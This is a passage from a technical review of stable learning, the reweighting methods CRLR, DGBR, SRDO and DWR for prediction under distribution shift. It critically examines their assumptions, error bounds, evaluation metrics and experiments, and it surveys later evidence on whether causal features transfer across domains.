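Before balancing, $P(Y=1)$ is 0.80 when $V=1$ and 0.20 when $V=0$, a gap of 0.60. After balancing, the probabilities are $(0.973+0.308)/2 = 0.64$ and $(0.692+0.027)/2 = 0.36$. The gap shrinks to 0.28, which is also the gap between $V=1$ and $V=0$ within each value of $S$. Balancing removes only the part of the correlation that came from the association between $V$ and $S$.

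A feature that is an effect of the label has the same result. Suppose there is no sample selection and $V$ is a copy of the label that is right 80 per cent of the time, such as a note that a doctor adds after the diagnosis. The joint distribution of $S$, $V$ and $Y$ is then the same as in the table, so no analysis of these data alone could tell the two cases apart.

For a classifier that uses both features, balancing does even less than the smaller gap suggests. The log-odds of $Y=1$ in the table are $-3.58 + 4.39\,S + 2.77\,V$. A logistic regression can represent this exactly, so with unlimited data and no penalties it gives $V$ the coefficient 2.77 with or without the weights. In an environment where selection favours $V \ne Y$ as strongly as it favours $V = Y$ here, the correct coefficient is $-2.77$. A sample with $S=V=1$ then has a 69 per cent chance of a positive label, but the classifier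 predicts 97 per cent.

In their first set of synthetic experiments, Kuang and colleagues select samples by whether $V$ equals $Y$. They acknowledge that this violates Assumption 1 and that they have no strict guarantee in this case, but argue that controlling for $S$ still reduces the correlation between $V$ and the outcome. In a second set, selection depends on a function of the stable features, so the assumption holds.

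The same limit appears in imitation learning, in which a program learns from recordings of an expert's actions. Proposition 1 of *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) states that reweighting the recorded situations cannot remove confounding bias. The paper treats choosing which variables to condition on and choosing the distribution for the loss as separate corrections that can be combined. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on bias in deep learning, assumes a model in which the label causes the features. It derives a conditional independence criterion for stable predictions, but relies on assumptions about which variables are unwanted shortcuts.

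### From causes to independent features

In 2018 the authors described their method in causal terms. The image paper defines causal variables as the direct causes of the outcome in a causal graph and states that the estimated coefficients "can imply causation". To estimate each coefficient, it treats all the other features as confounders, although some might be effects of the treatment or the label. The KDD paper is worded more cautiously. It gives a cat's ears, nose and whiskers as examples of "causal" variables and says that "structural" would be a better word in some applications.

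By 2019 the causal step had become optional. A slide in the tutorial by Cui and colleagues shows the "previous logic" as a chain from sample reweighting to independent variables, causal variables, and stable prediction. Below it, a "more direct logic" goes straight from independent variables to stable prediction. Dropping the causal step required a new explanation of why independence helps. If the model is correct and data are plentiful, unweighted regression already finds the right coefficients, as in the example above. The next two papers therefore studied incorrect models.

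Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, assume that the outcome is a linear function of the features plus noise and an error term $b(x)$, which is never larger than $\delta$ but may change between environments. Even with infinite data, least squares can miss the true coefficients by as much as

$$2\,\frac{\delta}{\gamma} + \delta,$$

where $\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. For two features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho \ge 0$, $\gamma^2 = 1-\rho$. If $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.3 for uncorrelated features and 2.1 for a correlation of 0.99. Strong correlation can thus turn a small modelling error into a large error in the coefficients, whether or not any feature is a cause.

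Their algorithm, the Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO), shuffles each column of the data separately to produce a second data set with the same individual features but no dependence between them. It then trains a classifier to tell shuffled samples from real ones, and weights each real sample by the odds that it came from the shuffled set. Computing the weights doesn't require labels, so it can be done before fitting any regression. Reweighting reduces the error due to $b(x)$ but increases the error due to noise, which is proportional to $\sigma/(\tilde\gamma\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}})$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\tilde\gamma$ is the value of $\gamma$ after weighting, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size.

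Kuang and colleagues' 2020 paper on Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR) criticizes both 2018 papers for ignoring misspecified models and for handling only binary features and outcomes. It considers a linear model that omits a nonlinear term $g(S)$, in which a noisy feature correlated with that term receives a nonzero coefficient even though it has no effect of its own. Making the features mutually independent would prevent this, but DWR's penalty removes only their pairwise covariances.

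As the collar example showed, pairwise balance is not always enough. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, let $Y = S_1 + S_2 + S_1S_2$, and let $V$ equal $S_1S_2$ in 90 per cent of samples, independently of $S_1$ and $S_2$. $V$ is uncorrelated with each stable feature, so DWR's penalty is zero with equal weights, but a linear regression still gives $V$ a coefficient of 0.8. SRDO targets full independence and would, with accurate weights, reduce this coefficient to zero. Kuang and colleagues report that DWR also reduces the correlation between noisy features and omitted terms in their experiments, but their theory does not guarantee this reduction.

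Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, explain such methods as feature selection. They define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set of features $S$ with

$$E[Y \mid S] = E[Y \mid X].$$

Suppose the weights depend only on the features and make them all independent with mean zero. In a weighted least-squares regression with infinite data, the coefficient of a feature $X_i$ is then $E_w[X_iY]/E_w[X_i^2]$, where $E_w$ is the weighted average. If $X_i$ is outside the set, the expected outcome depends only on features that are independent of $X_i$. The numerator is then $E_w[X_i]\,E_w[Y] = 0$, so the coefficient is zero even if the true relationship is nonlinear.

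The result for features inside the set is weaker. For each of them, some suitable weights give a nonzero coefficient, but not all do. If $Y = X_1^2$ and the weighted distribution of $X_1$ is symmetric around zero, the coefficient of $X_1$ is zero although $X_1$ determines the outcome. Xu and colleagues consider such failures very rare. Their error bound for finite data has one term that shrinks as the sample grows and another that depends on the weights' accuracy. Yu and colleagues, who build on the theorem, say one can hardly learn the ideal weights from a finite sample.

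The theorem applies to least squares with weights computed from the features alone, so it does not directly cover CRLR or GBR. It also assumes covariate shift, in which the distribution of the features changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. The minimal stable variable set is guaranteed to be stable only under this assumption. In the label-selection example, $E[Y \mid S=1]$ is 0.90 but $E[Y \mid S=1, V=1]$ is 0.973, so $V$ belongs to the minimal stable variable set of the training data, and the theorem gives no reason to expect its removal. When the assumption holds, the full set of features is also optimal in principle, but a model fitted to finite data has fewer irrelevant correlations to pick up if it uses the smallest set.

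In a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cui and Athey argued that when stability, explainability and fairness matter, ideas from causal inference can improve prediction itself, not only decisions about interventions. They presented stable learning as common ground between causal inference and machine learning. Xu and colleagues identified a case in which the two perspectives coincide. If $Y = f(S) + \varepsilon$, with noise $\varepsilon$ independent of all the features, then the minimal stable variable set is also the set of direct causes.

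## What the 2018 experiments measured, and later tests

The KDD paper's error bound is too loose to be informative for data sets of a few thousand samples, and the image paper has no error bound, so the case for CRLR and DGBR rests on experiments. Most of these experiments test whether the new algorithm performs better than ordinary classifiers under an artificial shift. Later studies tested whether the assumption behind the method holds for natural shifts, such as those between American states.

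### Two measures of error

Kuang and colleagues judge a model by two numbers, computed over a set $\mathcal{E}$ of test environments with data sets $D^e$:

$$\text{Average\_Error} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} \text{Error}(D^e),$$

$$\text{Stability\_Error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|-1}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\big(\text{Error}(D^e)-\text{Average\_Error}\big)^2}.$$

The second is the standard deviation of the error across environments, where the error is the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the predictions.

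Stability_Error means little on its own. A model that gives every sample a probability of 0.5 has an RMSE of exactly 0.5 in every environment, so it scores as perfectly stable even though it can't tell one sample from another. Lower error in some environments can also make the score worse. A model with errors of 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30 has a Stability_Error of 0.05, while one with an error of 0.40 in all four environments scores zero.

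Kuang and colleagues tuned all their algorithms to minimize Average_Error plus five times Stability_Error. A model with errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 scores 0.8 by that formula. The constant model scores 0.5, so tuning would select it even though it is less accurate in all three environments.

### Recognising objects in unfamiliar surroundings

The main test of CRLR used YFCC100M, a public collection of 100 million tagged images. Shen and colleagues took ten categories, such as dogs and churches, and divided each into five contexts. For dogs, these were grass, beach, car, sea and snow. They trained on images from three contexts, in proportions of 66, 17 and 17 per cent, then tuned on the fourth and tested on the fifth.

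They described the images with SURF, an older technique that summarizes small patches around distinctive points, and grouped similar patches into "visual words". Each feature stands for one visual word, so one can trace a coefficient back to a place in the picture. The baselines were logistic regression with and without the lasso's L1 penalty, a linear support vector machine, a neural network with three hidden layers, and the two-step alternative to joint training, which selects features first. The table compares CRLR with the best baseline in each column. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.

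| Category | Accuracy, CRLR | Accuracy, best baseline | F1, CRLR | F1, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.657 | 0.629 | 0.564 | 0.414 |
| Bridge | 0.617 | 0.644 | 0.472 | 0.450 |
| Car | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.678 | 0.588 |
| Cat | 0.669 | 0.617 | 0.597 | 0.523 |
| Church | 0.779 | 0.767 | 0.633 | 0.660 |
| Dog | 0.727 | 0.586 | 0.574 | 0.389 |
| Flower | 0.762 | 0.734 | 0.681 | 0.635 |
| Horse | 0.649 | 0.612 | 0.435 | 0.404 |
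| Train | 0.647 | 0.624 | 0.479 | 0.448 |
| Tree | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.620 | 0.618 |

CRLR leads in nine of ten categories on either measure. Its accuracy lead is 14 points for dogs, the example that both the paper and later talks rely on, and 0.6 to 5.2 points in the other eight categories where it is ahead. The paper gives no error margins, so it is hard to tell which of the small leads are real, though leading in nine of ten categories is unlikely to be luck.

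Shen and colleagues also measured how far the average training image differed from the average test image in each category. Dogs had the largest difference and the largest gain in F1, while churches had little difference and little gain. One would expect this pattern if balancing corrects for context, but they say only that the two quantities are correlated "to some degree".

For four categories, the paper also shows pictures of the five visual words that were most important to CRLR and the five most important to logistic regression. Most of CRLR's lie on the object, such as a dog's nose or fur, while many of logistic regression's lie in the background. In some of the train images, however, CRLR also relied on the background. The authors suggest that the trains' contexts differed too little for the balancing term to have much effect.

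A second image test, on the Office-Caltech dataset, gives weaker evidence than it seems to. The dataset contains pictures of objects from four sources: Amazon, a DSLR camera, a webcam and the Caltech collection. Training on one source and testing on another gives twelve pairs. CRLR was best in nine, but its mean accuracy was only slightly higher than that of logistic regression with an L1 penalty (0.895 against 0.888).

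CRLR handles only yes-or-no labels, but this data set has ten object categories. If the accuracies are averages over ten tasks of the form "laptop or not", a classifier that always predicted no would score exactly 0.900. CRLR's twelve results lie between 0.887 and 0.901, and for a given test source they hardly change with the training source. Either robustness or a classifier that nearly always predicted no could produce this pattern. F1 scores would distinguish the two, but the paper does not report them for this test.

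### Simulated shifts

For DGBR, Kuang and colleagues ran a larger set of simulations, varying the number of samples (1,000, 2,000 or 4,000), the number of features (20, 40 or 80) and the strength of the selection bias. Forty per cent of the features were stable. In one version the stable and noisy features were independent before selection, in another the stable features influenced the noisy ones, and in a third the noisy features influenced the stable ones.

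In the first set of simulations, which breaks Assumption 1, a sample whose noisy features match the label stays in the data with probability $r$, and any other sample stays with probability $1-r$. Training used $r = 0.65$, 0.75 or 0.85, and testing used a range of other values. When $r$ is below 0.5, the correlation between the noisy features and the label is reversed. Shen and colleagues used the same kind of selection in CRLR's simulations and tested at values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9.

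In the second set of simulations, which satisfies the assumption, selection depends on whether each noisy feature matches a combination of stable ones. The outcome has no random noise here and depends mostly on products of neighbouring features. With 20 features, each product has a coefficient of 10, while the linear terms have coefficients of 1 or −1. A logistic regression on the raw features cannot represent these products. These simulations therefore already involved misspecified models, which the group began to analyse a year later.

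The methods ranked the same in both sets of experiments. GBR was more stable than logistic regression, and DGBR was more stable than logistic regression on auto-encoded features. DGBR was also more accurate and more stable than GBR. Its advantage grew when samples were scarce relative to features. The result in the first set is encouraging because the algorithm helped where its theory offers no guarantee, but the result cannot confirm that theory.

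A simulation with 2,000 samples and 20 features gives more direct evidence that balancing is responsible for the gains, because it varied the strength of balancing, $\lambda_1$. As $\lambda_1$ increased, Average_Error and Stability_Error both fell at first. Beyond a certain point, Stability_Error kept falling while Average_Error slowly rose, because the algorithm was trading accuracy for balance. The penalty on uneven weights also worked best at an intermediate value. Too small a penalty let a few samples dominate, and too large a penalty prevented the weights from balancing anything.

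### The advertising data

Both papers use the data from the WeChat handbag advertisement. Kuang and colleagues first created an artificial shift by choosing four features with no association with the outcome and selecting training samples so that these features became correlated with likes. They tested the four algorithms at other bias rates, and DGBR was the most stable.

The second test is closer to a real application. The researchers trained the models on users aged 20 to 29, then tested them on that group and on users aged 30 to 39, 40 to 49, and 50 or over. DGBR did about as well as the baselines on the youngest group and had the lowest error on the three older ones. CRLR showed the same pattern in the image paper.

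DGBR did worse than the baselines on its own stability measure, though. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to differences between age groups in the share of users who liked the advertisement. When they resampled each group to match the 13.8 per cent share in the full data, DGBR had the best results on both measures.

This correction is justified because RMSE depends on how common the outcome is. If the features carry no information, the best possible model has an RMSE of 0.30 when 10 per cent of users like the advertisement and 0.40 when 20 per cent do, so even that model would look unstable.

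But resampling requires the labels of the test data, which nobody has when the model is in use. It also changes the relationship the method is supposed to learn. Equalizing the share of likes multiplies the odds of a like by the same factor for all users in an age group, but the factor differs between groups. Assumption 1, that $P(Y \mid S)$ is the same in every group, can therefore hold before resampling or after it, but not both.

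### Baselines and tuning

Shen and colleagues left out convolutional networks, the standard tool for image recognition by 2018. They explain that a few thousand images are too few to train one from scratch. They also ruled out pretrained networks because these had seen millions of images "covering almost all possible contexts", so no test context would have been new to them. Excluding pretrained networks is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the effect of balancing. However, the experiment doesn't show whether CRLR would help someone who has a pretrained network, and a network that has already seen dogs in the snow is itself a remedy for the problem.

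Kuang and colleagues compared DGBR only with other forms of logistic regression, explaining that DGBR is built on logistic regression and that balancing could be added to other methods too. Neither paper compares its method with one that learns from several environments, such as invariant causal prediction or domain generalization. But in the image test, the researchers had labelled the three training contexts themselves. Giving those labels to a domain generalization method would have shown how much a method loses by not using them.

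Tuning is a larger concern because it uses information that the problem statement excludes. CRLR's penalties were chosen on a fourth context, which is in effect a second environment. A user with only one training set would have to choose them some other way.

For DGBR, Kuang and colleagues made shifted validation sets by resampling the training data to change the distribution of the noisy features. They identified these features from the method's own estimates, choosing those with little effect after balancing. If the method misclassifies a noisy feature as stable, no validation set is designed to vary it, so tuning is unlikely to expose the error. Kuang and colleagues tuned the baselines on the same sets, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but GBR is the only baseline with a setting that acts on correlations between features.

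### How often the relationship itself changes

These tests don't show how common the favourable case is outside the laboratory. Five years later, Cui helped produce some of the best evidence on this. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied tabular data such as census records and taxi trips, and separated two reasons why a model loses accuracy in a new place. Either the mix of feature values is different, or the outcome is different for the same feature values. To tell these apart, they compared the model's accuracy in the two places on a shared distribution of features, where any remaining difference must come from $P(Y \mid X)$.

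They found 169 pairs of training and test populations with a loss of more than 8 percentage points. In 87 per cent of these pairs, a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ accounted for more than half of the loss. The table gives seven of their examples.

| Task and shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to $P(Y \mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
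| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last shift artificially by drawing both samples from California and changing only the proportion of young people, which is the kind of shift that stable learning assumes. The figures show that when a tabular model fails badly in a new place, covariate shift is usually not the main cause. They do not show how often $P(Y \mid X)$ changes in general, because the 169 pairs were chosen for their large losses.

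A model trained to predict whether Californians earn more than 50,000 dollars was right 81.7 per cent of the time in California and 71.4 per cent in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added a feature recording how well people speak English, accuracy rose by 8.3 points in Puerto Rico, to 79.7 per cent, but by only 0.1 points in California. A researcher with only the Californian data would have had almost no reason to include the feature, and reweighting the other features could not have made up for its absence.

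Liu and colleagues expect this problem to be rarer with images. People label images by looking at them, so the input usually contains what is needed to predict the label. If so, photos of dogs on grass fit the 2018 assumption much better than hospital records do.

### Whether causal features transfer better

The image paper assumed that predictions should rely on causal features when the data change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested that assumption on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks come from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023).

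They used published research to sort the features for each task. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the outcome and are unlikely to be influenced by it. "Arguably causal" features form a wider set that also includes doubtful cases. For diabetes, education and former smoking are causal, while obesity is only arguably so, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure is anti-causal, meaning it is an effect of diabetes.

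They trained about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, models with every available feature had the highest accuracy in both the original domain and the new one, up to the margin of error. The wider causal set also beat the narrow one, up to the margin of error. Causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy between domains either. In seven tasks that loss was significantly smaller with all features. The causal set had a smaller loss only for hospital mortality, where the causal model simply predicted the more common outcome. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

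The narrow causal sets were often very small: 4 of 25 features for diabetes, 8 of 54 for voting and 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality. They therefore performed poorly partly because they lacked information. That explanation works less well for the wider sets, which had 17, 36 and 1,445 features for the same tasks and still did not beat the full set. The result also did not depend on single mistakes in sorting the features, because adding or removing one feature at a time did not change the conclusion. The exception was a task about pupils' answers to exercises, where models did better without the feature for the skill being tested, even though that feature is almost certainly a cause.

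The causal learning algorithms Nastl and Hardt tried, including invariant risk minimization, need several training domains, and none did better than standard models trained on the wider causal set. The study did not include CRLR, DGBR or any other balancing method, so it is evidence about the premise of the 2018 papers rather than their algorithms. It counts more against the image paper's version of that premise than the KDD paper's, because the KDD paper does not require stable features to be causes.

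### Why all features often win

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the causal features in these data sets were not stable. They re-examined three tasks with large gaps between the two kinds of model. The relationships between the outcome and several features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, changed a great deal between domains, while those for many non-causal features hardly changed. They infer that either the labels are wrong or there are unmeasured confounders. This defends the theory, but anyone using causal features would face the same difficulty in choosing them.

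They also simulate a case where using only the causal feature can improve prediction. The outcome is $y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$, where $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ are the non-causal ones, and $s$ is 1 in training. The model with all features predicts better if $s$ stays at 1, but the model with $x$ alone predicts better if $s$ becomes −1.

If $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent with mean zero and data are unlimited, the squared error apart from the noise is $(1-s)^2v$ with all features and $s^2v$ with $x$ alone, where $v$ is the variance of $\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$. Dropping the non-causal features therefore reduces the error only if $s$ falls below one half, that is, if their relationship with the outcome loses more than half its strength.

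Salaudeen and colleagues (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, similarly conclude that a benchmark data set can reveal the advantage of causal features only if the misleading correlations reverse or become weak enough in the new domain. The 2018 simulations meet this condition by design, because their test environments include bias rates that reverse the correlation. The natural shifts in Nastl and Hardt's tasks apparently do not meet it.

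Hidden confounders are another possible explanation. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) considers an unobserved variable that influences both the features and the outcome and whose distribution differs between environments. In its example, the outcome rises with $X$ within every environment but falls with $X$ in a regression on the pooled data. Adding a feature that is informative about the hidden variable improves predictions in new environments, even if that feature does not cause the outcome. The paper proves that a model here has to learn relationships specific to each environment and cannot rely on invariant ones alone. A method that is trained on one environment and discards features that look noisy could therefore discard the feature it needs as a proxy for the hidden variable.

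The stable learning group has since narrowed its claim. In their 2025 paper on weight averaging, Yu and colleagues limit the task to covariate shift and say that DWR and SRDO need an enormous sample to work. For changes in $P(Y \mid X)$, Liu and colleagues recommend first finding where the relationship has changed, then collecting the missing variables or a small sample from the new population.
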